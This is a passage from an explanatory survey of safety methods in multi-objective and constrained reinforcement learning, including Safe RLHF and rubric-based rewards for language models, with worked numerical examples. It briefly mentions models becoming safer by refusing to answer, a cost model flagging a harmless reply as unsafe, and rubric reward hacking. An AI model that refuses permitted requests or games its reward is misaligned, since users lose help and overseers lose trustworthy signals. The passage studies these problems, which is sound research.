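A learning agent follows such an ordering by estimating how much safety it can achieve after each possible action and discarding all but the safest actions. It then compares the remaining actions on the next objective, and so on down the list. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) credits Skalse and others with a 2022 family of learning algorithms that do this, with convergence results. It also describes a 2015 method by Wray and others that allows each objective to fall short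 of its best value by an acceptable amount. Without this slack, the lower objectives would hardly ever matter, because two estimated safety scores are rarely exactly equal.

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate strict priority with an agent that has four steps to plan and faces a 10 percent risk of an unsafe outcome in some states. The agent gives up a high reward to go in a safer direction, but goes for the reward when both directions are equally safe. Their "Safety First" axiom applies to any risk, however small, so it ranks every plan with some chance of the unsafe outcome below every plan with none. This seems sensible when the risk is 10 percent, but a driverless car that followed the same ordering for fatal crashes would slow down to remove a one-in-a-million risk, and would stay parked if that were safer still.

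### Curves that make large losses count more

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, looked for something between a weighted sum and a threshold. They pass each score $x$ through a curve and add up the results. Their best-performing curve, which they call SFELLA, is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

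The curve is concave, so each further gain adds less than the one before and each further loss subtracts more. In the three-policy example, the balanced policy scores $2\ln 5 \approx 3.22$, which beats the $\ln 11 \approx 2.40$ that each extreme scores. If we applied the curve to averages, the balanced policy would lose to the coin toss, whose average of (5, 5) scores 3.58.

The gain needed to offset a loss grows very quickly with the size of the loss. A gain of about 4.6 on one objective offsets a loss of 1 on another, but offsetting a loss of 2 requires a gain of 594, and a loss of 3 requires about 194 million. As in a weighted sum, a large enough benefit can offset any harm, but a robot will rarely find one large enough to offset a severe harm.

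The gain needed to offset a harm depends heavily on the units. If the designers record the same harm on a scale ten times coarser, the loss of 3 becomes 0.3, and a gain of 0.42 is enough to offset it. Smith and colleagues designed the curve for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3. They suggest rescaling each objective to fit, but didn't do so in these experiments.

They tested their curves in four small grid worlds. In the two bottle tasks, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one at any step while it holds two. Dropped bottles shatter in one version, but the agent can pick them up in the other. In the doors task, the fastest route leaves doors open. In the last task, named after the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent can clear its path quickly by pushing a box into a corner, but it can't get the box out again. The table gives average performance during training, with side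 effects counted.

| Task | Concave curve | Threshold | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

The curve beat the threshold in three tasks and lost badly in the fourth. The three wins were more in learning speed than in the final result, because the best new curve and the threshold performed about equally well after training. Learning speed still matters for a robot that learns around real people and breakable objects. But the results were also fragile. When the researchers multiplied the safety scores in the breakable-bottles task by 100, the curve's score fell to −3.49, below both the threshold and the plain sum. The curve also lost its lead in that task when they applied it to each reward as it arrived instead of to the agent's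 predicted totals.

The threshold did poorly with breakable bottles partly because some agents stopped doing anything useful. An agent that has picked up two bottles can't put one down, and each step it takes while carrying both could cause a breakage that would take it past its threshold, so it ranks standing still above finishing the job. The concave curve always gives the task some weight, so an agent using it has a reason to keep moving.

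Smith and colleagues expect this "decision paralysis" to become more common as designers add objectives, because almost any action will be bad for at least one of them. They propose that the agent ask a person for help when the curve rules out a plan that would have been chosen under a plain sum and no other usable plan is available. This is a sensible trigger for conflicts between listed harms, but it wouldn't prompt a question about an unlisted harm, which has no score and so can't cause a plan to be ruled out.

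### A weight large enough for one environment

Weighted sums are much easier to train on than the alternatives, since any standard algorithm can maximise them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) keeps the weighted sum and calculates a weight large enough to guarantee ethical behaviour in a particular environment.

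They give the agent three rewards: one for its own task, a penalty for breaking norms, and a bonus for praiseworthy acts. Keeping the penalty and the bonus separate prevents the agent from making up for broken norms with good deeds. They call a policy ethical if it achieves the best possible total on both ethical rewards at once, and ethical-optimal if it also does as well at its task as any ethical policy can.

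Their theorem states that if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite weight on the ethical rewards makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. To see why, take an unethical policy $\pi$ and an ethical-optimal policy $\pi^*$. Let $V_0$ be the expected task reward and $V_E$ the sum of the two expected ethical rewards. The ethical-optimal policy scores higher if the weight $w$ satisfies

$$w > \frac{V_0(\pi) - V_0(\pi^*)}{V_E(\pi^*) - V_E(\pi)}.$$

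The denominator is positive because $\pi$ falls short on at least one ethical reward, so a large enough weight makes $\pi$ suboptimal. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so a weight above the largest of their thresholds makes every unethical one suboptimal.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues work this out for a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw it at a bystander, move it aside without hitting anyone, or take it to a bin.

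| Policy | Task reward | Norm penalty | Praise bonus | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws it at the bystander | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoids the bystander | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Takes it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

They choose a weight of 0.71, and an agent trained with it learned to take the rubbish to the bin. Their algorithm finds the weight by computing the relevant part of the convex hull, picking out the policies with the best ethical totals, and solving the inequalities. This requires a model of the environment small enough to solve.

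The guarantee doesn't carry over to other environments. If throwing the rubbish saved enough time to earn 10 more points, that policy would score 7.57 at a weight of 0.71, against 2.29 for using the bin. The agent would go back to throwing rubbish at people until someone recalculated the weight. (It would have to exceed about 1.14.)

There may also be no ethical policy. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. It should avoid pushing people off the bridge and should rescue people who have fallen into the water. If it can reach a drowning person in time only by pushing someone else in, no policy achieves the best total for both duties, so the theorem does not apply. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the theorem with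 a single score for all ethical behaviour. A single score always has a maximum, but someone must first decide how many rescues would justify pushing one person off the bridge.

The method also takes the ethical rewards as given. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues separate specifying these rewards from weighting them, and address only the weighting. If the designers of the rubbish game had not thought of the bystander, changing the weight on the praise bonus would not add a penalty for hitting the bystander.

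### Whether one score is enough

These methods bear on a broader dispute about whether intelligent agents need more than one reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a scalar reward, meaning a single number. They wrote that a scalar "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk (quoted in Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough*, 2021). They treat multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will also cover the special cases.

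The per-run budget gives this view more support than a weighted sum does. Singh and colleagues trained that agent with an ordinary algorithm for maximising a single score. At each step, they rewarded it with the change in $u$ since the previous step. These rewards add up to the value of the whole run, though not exactly if the agent discounts later rewards. With a game score of 30 and a budget of one, the first killing lowers $u$ by about 1 point and the second by about 31. The reward for the same act depends on what has already happened, so the agent needs to observe its running totals. A single-number Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can express the budget if the state includes those totals, but not otherwise.

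Vamplew and colleagues reply that single rewards are the special case, because a single number is a list of length one. Methods for lists therefore also work for single rewards, while the reverse isn't true. They point out that weighted sums miss some compromises and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. Probably their most practical argument is that an agent that has learned about each entry separately can adapt almost at once when people decide that privacy matters more than they had thought, whereas an agent that sees only a total has no basis for adapting. They also argue that even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would make it a bad way to do so.

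Their evidence from biology is more ambiguous. They note that animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, and that pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait. But they also say that evolution produced these drives while optimising only for reproductive fitness. This suggests that a single criterion can produce an agent with many objectives, although the process took a very long time and did not avoid harm along the way.

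Shakerinava and colleagues show more exactly where the two sides differ. They start from four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to justify maximising expected utility. If someone's preferences between gambles are complete, transitive, independent and continuous, they can be represented by giving each gamble a single number. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy all but continuity can still be represented numerically, but each gamble may need a list of numbers, compared in strict order of priority.

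Continuity means that if one outcome is better than a second, which is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. Suppose a safe delivery on time is worth 10, a safe late delivery is worth 6, and a death is worth −1,000,000. A fast delivery with a probability $p$ of killing someone is better than a safe late one if

$$10 - 1{,}000{,}010\,p > 6,$$

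which is true for any risk below about four in a million. A larger penalty makes the acceptable risk smaller but never reduces it to zero. Anyone who thinks that no risk of death, however tiny, could justify an earlier parcel has to reject continuity, and no single score can represent that view.

Independence means that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when we mix both with the same third gamble in the same proportions. A threshold on average safety violates this. With a threshold of 4, the idle policy beats the reckless one. But if we mix the idle policy into each 40 percent of the time, the reckless mixture averages (6, 4) and wins. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom for decisions over time, memorylessness, under which past events don't change preferences about the future. The per-run budget violates memorylessness because a killing matters far more once the agent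 has used up its budget.

| Rule | Axiom it violates | Can a single score express the whole ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | None | Yes |
| Budget for each run | Memorylessness | Yes, if the agent tracks its running totals |
| Strict priority for safety | Continuity | No |
| Threshold on averages | Independence | No |

The last column is about the whole ranking of policies. A single score can often select the best policy even if it gets the rest of the ranking wrong, as the ethical weight does for a finite environment. Silver and his co-authors therefore have a strong case if an agent reaches the best policy and its environment stays the same. Vamplew and his co-authors have the better case when training stops early, the environment changes, or people revise their priorities, because the rest of the ranking then matters too.

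Strict priority is also less appealing as a goal than its theoretical safety suggests. People accept a tiny risk of death for ordinary convenience whenever they drive, so for most harms they seem to accept that an ordinary benefit can outweigh a small enough risk (continuity). For the delivery robot, a harm budget for each run or a steep penalty curve looks more useful than strict priority, which would keep it parked.

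### A harm with no entry in the list

If two outcomes have identical lists of scores, every rule in this section treats them as equal, whatever else differs between them.

Omitting a harm can even determine which action is chosen. If the delivery robot's list of harms leaves out privacy, reading customers' messages has a benefit of 8, the careful route has a benefit of 6, and neither has any listed harm. Reading the messages therefore Pareto-dominates the careful route. A weighted sum, strict priority, a threshold on each harm, the concave curve and an ethical weight of any size all select it.

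A concave curve can still help when a harm missing from the reward function comes with a listed one. If the robot has to do 1 unit of property damage to reach the messages, an equal-weight sum still favours reading them. Under the curve, that plan scores 0.48 and the careful route scores 1.95, so the robot doesn't read the messages. The curve penalises the damage more heavily and adds less for the extra benefit. But if the robot can reach the messages without doing the damage, the curve also favours reading them.

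Dargasz describes the same failure in the bridge example. A robot has not yet learned that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, so it ignores the drowning person and continues its delivery. It faces no conflict because the delivery is the only reason it considers when deciding what to do.

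## Setting a separate limit on each harm

A penalty weight sets how much each unit of harm reduces the reward, but people can sometimes more easily say how much harm they would tolerate. The owner of the delivery robot may not know how many delivered parcels would make up for a broken fence, but may be sure that she would accept at most one broken fence a year. A constrained Markov decision process lets designers set that limit directly.

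### Limits and multipliers

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form with $m$ costs:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

$J_R$ is the expected return. Each cost $C_i$ measures one harm, $J_{C_i}$ is its expected total over a run, and $d_i$ is the limit on that total. The robot might have one limit for injury and another for property damage.

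A training algorithm doesn't know in advance which policies meet the limits. The usual solution is to turn each limit into an adjustable penalty, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \,[\,J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i\,], \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are the Lagrange multipliers. The method works like a game against an opponent who sets the multipliers to make $L$ as small as possible. If a policy exceeds a limit, the opponent can make $L$ as low as it likes by raising that limit's multiplier. If the policy meets every limit, the lowest value the opponent can reach is $J_R$, by setting every multiplier to zero. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest $J_R$ among those that meet every limit.

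If some policy meets every limit with room to spare, the opponent can also move first without changing the result. With the multipliers fixed, the terms $\lambda_i d_i$ are the same for every policy, so the agent just maximises a weighted sum with $\lambda_i$ as the weights. The opponent then adjusts each multiplier according to how far the cost is from its limit:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,[\,J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i\,]\}$$

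Here $\eta$ is the step size. A multiplier rises while its limit is exceeded and falls while there is slack.

Suppose the robot has a safe policy with a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, a fast policy with a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, and a cost limit of 4. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, the safe policy scores 0 and the fast one scores $10 - 10\lambda$, so the robot chooses the fast policy whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. The table starts at $\lambda = 0.5$ and uses a step size of 0.1.

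| Update | Multiplier | Score of fast policy | Policy chosen | Cost minus limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | Fast | +6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −1 | Safe | −4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3 | Fast | +6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | −3 | Safe | −4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | Fast | +6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −5 | Safe | −4 | 1.1 |

After the sixth update the multiplier is back at 1.1, so updates 2 to 6 repeat forever. The robot is fast in two of every five updates, which gives an average cost of exactly 4, but neither policy has that cost on its own. If training stops at update 5, the designers get a robot that far exceeds the limit, and if it stops at update 6, they get one that earns no reward.

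Real policies usually change more gradually than this, but Hazra and colleagues report that multiplier methods tend to oscillate and violate limits in practice. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) add in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that these methods guarantee that the limit is met only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible.

Limits do have an important advantage over fixed weights, which can stop working when the harmful behaviour becomes more profitable, as happened in the rubbish-throwing game. If the robot's fast policy came to be worth 20 instead of 10, a fixed weight of 1.5 would no longer deter it. An adjustable multiplier would rise until it hovered around 2, and the average cost would stay at 4.

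With several limits, each multiplier moves separately. If injury is at 7 and privacy loss is at 2, each with a limit of 6, a step size of 0.1 raises the injury multiplier by 0.1 and lowers the privacy multiplier by 0.4, stopping at zero. A listed harm that stays well within its limit therefore ends up with a weight of zero, just like an omitted harm. Unlike an omitted harm's weight, though, its multiplier will rise if the harm ever exceeds the limit.

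### What a limit on the average permits

If the robot uses the fast policy in a fraction $p$ of its runs, its average reward and average cost are both $10p$. The cost limit of 4 means $p$ can be at most 0.4, so the best policy is to use the fast policy in 40 percent of runs, which earns an average reward of 4.

No fixed penalty per unit of cost makes this mixture score higher than all others. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, a mixture scores $10p(1-\lambda)$, which is highest at $p = 1$ if $\lambda$ is below 1 and at $p = 0$ if $\lambda$ is above 1. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every mixture scores zero, so the one that meets the limit scores no better than the rest.

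The mixture meets the limit, but 40 percent of its runs still have a cost of 10. A limit on the average can permit much worse runs if they are rare enough. For a cost that is never negative, an average limit of $d$ guarantees only that

$$P(C \ge x) \le \frac{d}{x}.$$

With a limit of 4, as many as 4 percent of runs could have a cost of 100, or one run in 250 could have a cost of 1,000.

A per-run limit instead restricts the share of runs that may go over, for example $P(C > 4) \le 0.05$. The robot could then be fast in at most 5 percent of its runs, and its average reward would fall from 4 to 0.5. If no run may exceed the limit, the robot can never be fast. In the Craftax experiments described earlier, agents with a per-run budget had fewer bad runs than agents with an average limit, although the gap was small in one of the two tasks.

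A limit on the average works well for harms that add up across runs, such as noise or road wear, because a quiet day makes up for a loud one. It works poorly for serious injuries, for the reason given in the coin-tossing robot example.

### Shared and separate limits

Designers can limit several harms by capping their total or by capping each one separately. The table compares a joint limit of 10 on injury and privacy loss with a separate limit of 6 on each.

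| Injury | Privacy loss | Joint limit of 10 | Separate limits of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Met | Met |
| 0 | 10 | Met | Exceeded |
| 6 | 6 | Exceeded | Met |

The joint limit treats a policy that causes 5 units of each harm the same as one that causes 10 units of privacy loss and no injury. A robot that maximises reward can have a reason to concentrate harm. Suppose it earns 1 extra point for each unit of injury it causes and 2 for each unit of privacy loss. Under the joint limit, it causes 10 units of privacy loss and earns 20 extra points. Under separate limits of 6 units, it causes 6 units of each harm and earns 18.

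Separate limits aren't always stricter than a joint limit, since they allow a total of 12. Designers who care about both the total and its distribution can impose the two separate limits and the joint one. However, a joint limit requires them to decide how many units of privacy loss equal one injury, the kind of judgment that limits were supposed to avoid.

### Safe RLHF and its single cost score

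Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023 to apply a constrained objective to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that earlier methods generally trained one reward model for both helpfulness and safety, or combined two scores by a rule of thumb. A model could then become safer by refusing to answer, or more helpful by answering dangerous requests.

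Safe RLHF collects separate judgments about which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgments train a reward model $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and the harm judgments train a cost model $c(x,y)$. Training then maximises the language model's average reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero. A further term in the objective keeps the model close to its behaviour before this training.

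The cost model learns from comparisons through the formula

$$P(y_1 \text{ is more harmful than } y_2) = \sigma\big(c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two costs matters here, so the formula doesn't determine which responses should be above or below zero. Safe RLHF therefore adds training terms that push harmful responses up and harmless ones down.

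The test prompts in the Safe RLHF code repository cover eight categories: crime, immoral behaviour, insults, emotional harm, privacy, social bias, pornography and physical harm. The cost model produces a single score for overall harmfulness, so Safe RLHF sets one limit for all the categories together. A language model could meet that limit while becoming somewhat more willing to reveal private addresses, if it also became much less insulting. Separate limits would require a cost score for each category, and probably many more human judgments.

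Researchers who later retrained models with Safe RLHF for comparison found large improvements over the starting model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Safe RLHF raised a 3-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses from 55 to 93 percent. The same cost model guided the training and scored the responses, so the figure may be too favourable. The 2025 comparison by Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge on 100 new prompts. Safe RLHF's response was less harmful than the starting model's in 77 percent of cases and more harmful in 6 percent, and it was more helpful in 76 percent and less helpful in 16 percent.

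### Testing the limit before release

Safe RLHF estimates average cost from a sample, so a model can appear to meet its limit by luck. The high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues addresses this by setting aside some prompts for a final safety test. During training, it adds a safety margin to the estimated cost, so that the finished model is more likely to pass. It then computes an upper bound on the average cost from $n$ test responses:

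$$U = \bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost relative to the limit, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $t$ depends on the required confidence. If $U$ is above zero, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

Suppose the average is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10, and the designers want 90 percent confidence. With 4,000 test responses, $U$ is about −0.3 and the model passes. With 100 responses, $U$ is about 0.8, so the method rejects the same model for lack of evidence.

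The researchers prove that the method returns a model over the limit with at most the chosen probability, here 10 percent. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution and that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test used. The method had no failures in 30 trials with a small model. This is only moderate evidence for the 10 percent guarantee, because a method that failed 10 percent of the time would have about a 4 percent chance of passing all 30. In one trial at each of five increasingly strict limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged the new method's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 percent of cases and more harmful in 29 percent.

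The guarantee is harder to interpret because the researchers train the cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's extra terms. Adding 5 to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well but could make a passing model fail. The test can therefore establish that the average cost is below zero, but not that zero corresponds to an acceptable level of harm.

### Penalties that begin at the limit

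Pandit and colleagues avoid adjusting the multiplier by applying a fixed penalty only to the excess over the limit. The language model maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\{0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\}.$$

For the delivery robot, this is $10p - \lambda \max\{0,\, 10p - 4\}$. Fast runs add reward without any penalty until they make up 40 percent of all runs. Beyond that, if $\lambda$ is above 1, each further fast run adds more penalty than reward. Every such $\lambda$ therefore makes the 40 percent mixture the only optimum, which no ordinary weighted sum could do.

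Pandit and colleagues' theorem gives the size of penalty needed in general. The policy that maximises their objective must score at least as high on it as the best policy within the limit. The amount by which its cost exceeds the limit, multiplied by $\lambda$, therefore can't be larger than its extra reward. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the excess is at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. With a maximum reward of 10, a $\lambda$ of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. (If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, which the theorem also allows, the extra reward could be $2R_{\max}$ and the bound doubles.) In their experiments, they chose a moderate $\lambda$ by trial instead of computing it from this bound. They also note that their objective limits average cost, not the cost of each response.

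Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people had marked safe or unsafe. Comparisons can make a harmless response look dangerous if it is paired with an even safer one. They can also outweigh the safety labels, because five responses provide ten comparisons but only five labels, and 20 responses provide 190 comparisons but only 20 labels. One reply advised a novelist that picking a lock requires a lockpick. Safe RLHF's cost model scored it 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the classifier scored it 0.05.

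In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new method had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 54 percent for helpfulness and 59 percent for harmlessness, with ties counted as half a win. The gap was larger on 120 manipulative prompts, but those responses were judged by the new method's own classifier, which marked 106 of the new method's responses safe and 22 of Safe RLHF's. Of 786 Safe RLHF responses that the classifier marked safe, human reviewers judged 72 unsafe. A language model trained to satisfy the classifier would not be penalised for harms like these.

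Hazra and colleagues use a fixed penalty for simulated robots, with a separate term for each cost. Their penalty begins to act before the limit. If $x$ is the cost minus its limit, the penalty grows in proportion to $x$ above the limit, and below it equals

$$\alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1).$$

This is negative, so the robot earns a bonus for staying under the limit. The bonus levels off at $\alpha$, which prevents the robot from giving up on its task to become ever safer. On three sets of simulated tasks, the method had the lowest total violations in two and was slightly above the best in the third. A smaller $\alpha$ led to higher rewards but frequent violations.

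They state that the method finds an optimal policy for the original constrained problem if the fixed weight is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. This doesn't hold exactly in the two-policy example, where the optimal multiplier is 1. With a weight of 2 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the bonus makes the robot settle at an average cost of about 3.65 instead of 4. The error is small and keeps the cost below the limit, but the robot gives up some reward it could have earned.

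### Limiting rare and severe costs

All these methods limit an average. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues instead compare the full range of costs with those of a reference model. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of responses do not exceed, so that $Q(0.9)$ marks the start of the worst tenth. They require

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\}\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

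where $\kappa$ is the required improvement and $w$ sets how much each part of the range counts. Equal weights treat ordinary and severe costs alike, while other choices concentrate on the worst responses.

The choice of weights matters because the formula counts improvements but ignores deterioration. Suppose every response from the reference model has a harm score of 10, while a new model's responses score 0 in 90 percent of cases and 100 in the rest. With equal weights, the formula gives an improvement of 9, even though the average hasn't changed and the worst tenth of responses is ten times as bad. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the improvement is zero and the new model fails. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the full guarantee holds only if no part of the range gets worse, a condition they say tends to be met as training converges.

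Their experiments also favour weights on severe costs, with differences of a few percentage points.

| Method | Responses judged safe |
|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| Weight on the worst responses only | 97% |
| Three schemes that increase the weight smoothly towards the worst | 96% |
| Weight that increases in a straight line | 94% |
| Equal weights | 92% |
| Weight on a single point in the range | 88% |

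The version that accounted only for the worst responses produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and it was less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an AI judge rated its responses better than Safe RLHF's in 29 percent of cases, worse in 25 percent, and tied in the rest. This is weak evidence of an advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

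### Setting the multiplier after training

Designers can also apply a limit without retraining the language model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sample several responses and select the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. They find $\lambda$ in advance from a small set of prompts.

Their objective includes a term that keeps the new policy close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a given $\lambda$, the best policy is then

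$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference matters. Average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search can find the right value. If the cost is above the limit, the search tries a larger $\lambda$, and otherwise it tries a smaller one.

The reference term also removes the jump between the robot's safe and fast policies, so a single multiplier can produce a mixture of the two. If the reference uses each policy half the time and $\beta$ is 1, a multiplier of about 1.04 makes the robot fast in 40 percent of runs, though each fast run still has a cost of 10.

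For one small language model, the search gave a multiplier of 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The method did better than the other approaches that left the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF still had the best overall balance of helpfulness and safety. When GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, changing the multiplier made almost no difference. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate reward and cost models, so they seem to have measured largely the same quality. Evaluators who want to know whether a limit works, like the designers who set it, therefore need to measure harm separately from helpfulness.

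### Meeting the limits throughout learning

A robot that learns in the real world can cause harm during training. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent with several objectives and several costs can, with high probability, stay within every limit from the first run to the last. They describe their algorithms as the first efficient ones to guarantee this for multiple objectives.

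Their method begins with a policy that the designers know to be safe, such as a cautious driving program that someone wrote by hand. As the agent learns, it assumes that rewards are as high as its data plausibly allow, which encourages it to explore, and that costs are as high as the data plausibly allow. At the start of each run, it chooses at random between the known safe policy and a new one. If $\bar{c}$ is the highest plausible cost of the new policy, $\tau$ is the limit and $\gamma$ is the cost of the safe policy, it must choose the safe one with probability

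$$\psi = \frac{\bar{c} - \tau}{\bar{c} - \gamma}$$

whenever $\bar{c}$ exceeds $\tau$. This makes the average of the two costs equal to the limit even in the worst plausible case. With several limits, the agent uses the largest probability that any of them requires.

Suppose the robot's fast policy has a true cost of 10, but early data are consistent with a cost as high as 20. With a limit of 4, the robot takes the safe policy in 80 percent of runs, and its true average cost is only 2. Once it has learned that the cost is 10, it takes the safe policy in 60 percent of runs. A robot can therefore achieve "zero constraint violation" and still have a cost of 10 in 40 percent of its runs. Li and colleagues also cover limits on individual steps, but these too apply to the expected cost at each step.

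The guarantee requires finite sets of states and actions, and a known policy that keeps every harm strictly below its limit. The agent must also know how much of each harm that policy causes, although Li and colleagues show that it can estimate these amounts by running the policy repeatedly. If no safe policy is known, the agent has to find one, and may exceed the limits by a bounded total amount while searching.

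The gap between the learned policy and the best safe one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds of learning. The bound on this gap also depends on how far below the limits the designer's starting safe policy stays. Halving that margin makes the main term four times larger, so the agent may need 16 times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee.

Li and colleagues also point out that designers can't find the best safe policies by listing the best unrestricted ones and deleting those that break the limits. If an unsafe policy scores 5 on both speed and energy use, a safe policy that scores 4 on both won't be on the list, even though it may be the best choice once the unsafe one is ruled out.

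### Why the guarantees cover only listed costs

If privacy loss has no limit, the robot still reads customers' messages, as it did under the combining rules described earlier. A multiplier can't prevent this because the robot stays within the injury and property limits. A per-run limit doesn't help either, because the robot causes no injury or property damage in any run.

Tightening the limit on a listed harm can cause the omitted harm, as adding a penalty could. If the designers cut the limit on property damage from 8 units to zero, the robot switches from the fence to the messages.

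None of the proofs in this section places a limit on a harm that isn't listed as a cost. Each proof starts from a reward and a set of costs, and its result covers only those costs. If we take any environment that satisfies the assumptions and add an unlisted harm of any size to any of its policies, the assumptions still hold. The algorithm also behaves exactly as before, because nothing it observes or computes has changed. The theorem is therefore true however large the unlisted harm is. Greater statistical confidence doesn't help, because more data only make the estimates of the listed costs more accurate.

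A learned cost model can penalise an unlisted harm, but only if raters notice it and the model learns from the few examples they mark. Otherwise, responses that leak private information, for instance, will pass the safety test. Li and colleagues' known safe policy doesn't necessarily prevent unlisted harms either. A hand-written controller may protect privacy because its programmer cared about it, and using that controller often would then reduce privacy violations. But the theorem requires only that the controller meet the listed limits, and one that reads every customer's messages could meet them too. Designers can try to infer missing limits from people's behaviour, but these guarantees don't apply to a harm until it has its own cost and limit.

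## Written scoring criteria for language models and what they leave out

No simple test can score an answer to an open-ended medical or scientific question. Developers therefore often write a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) and have a second language model, the judge, decide whether a response meets each one. People can read a rubric and look for gaps, which is harder with a learned cost model like the one in Safe RLHF.

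### From a rubric to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formula. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion's description is true of the response and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

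$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A response earns points for each desirable feature it has and for each listed fault it avoids. Dividing the points by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The table shows an invented rubric and the judge's verdicts on two answers.

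| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises her to ask a doctor or pharmacist | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | +2 | No | Yes |
| Tells her to stop taking the blood thinner | −5 | No | No |

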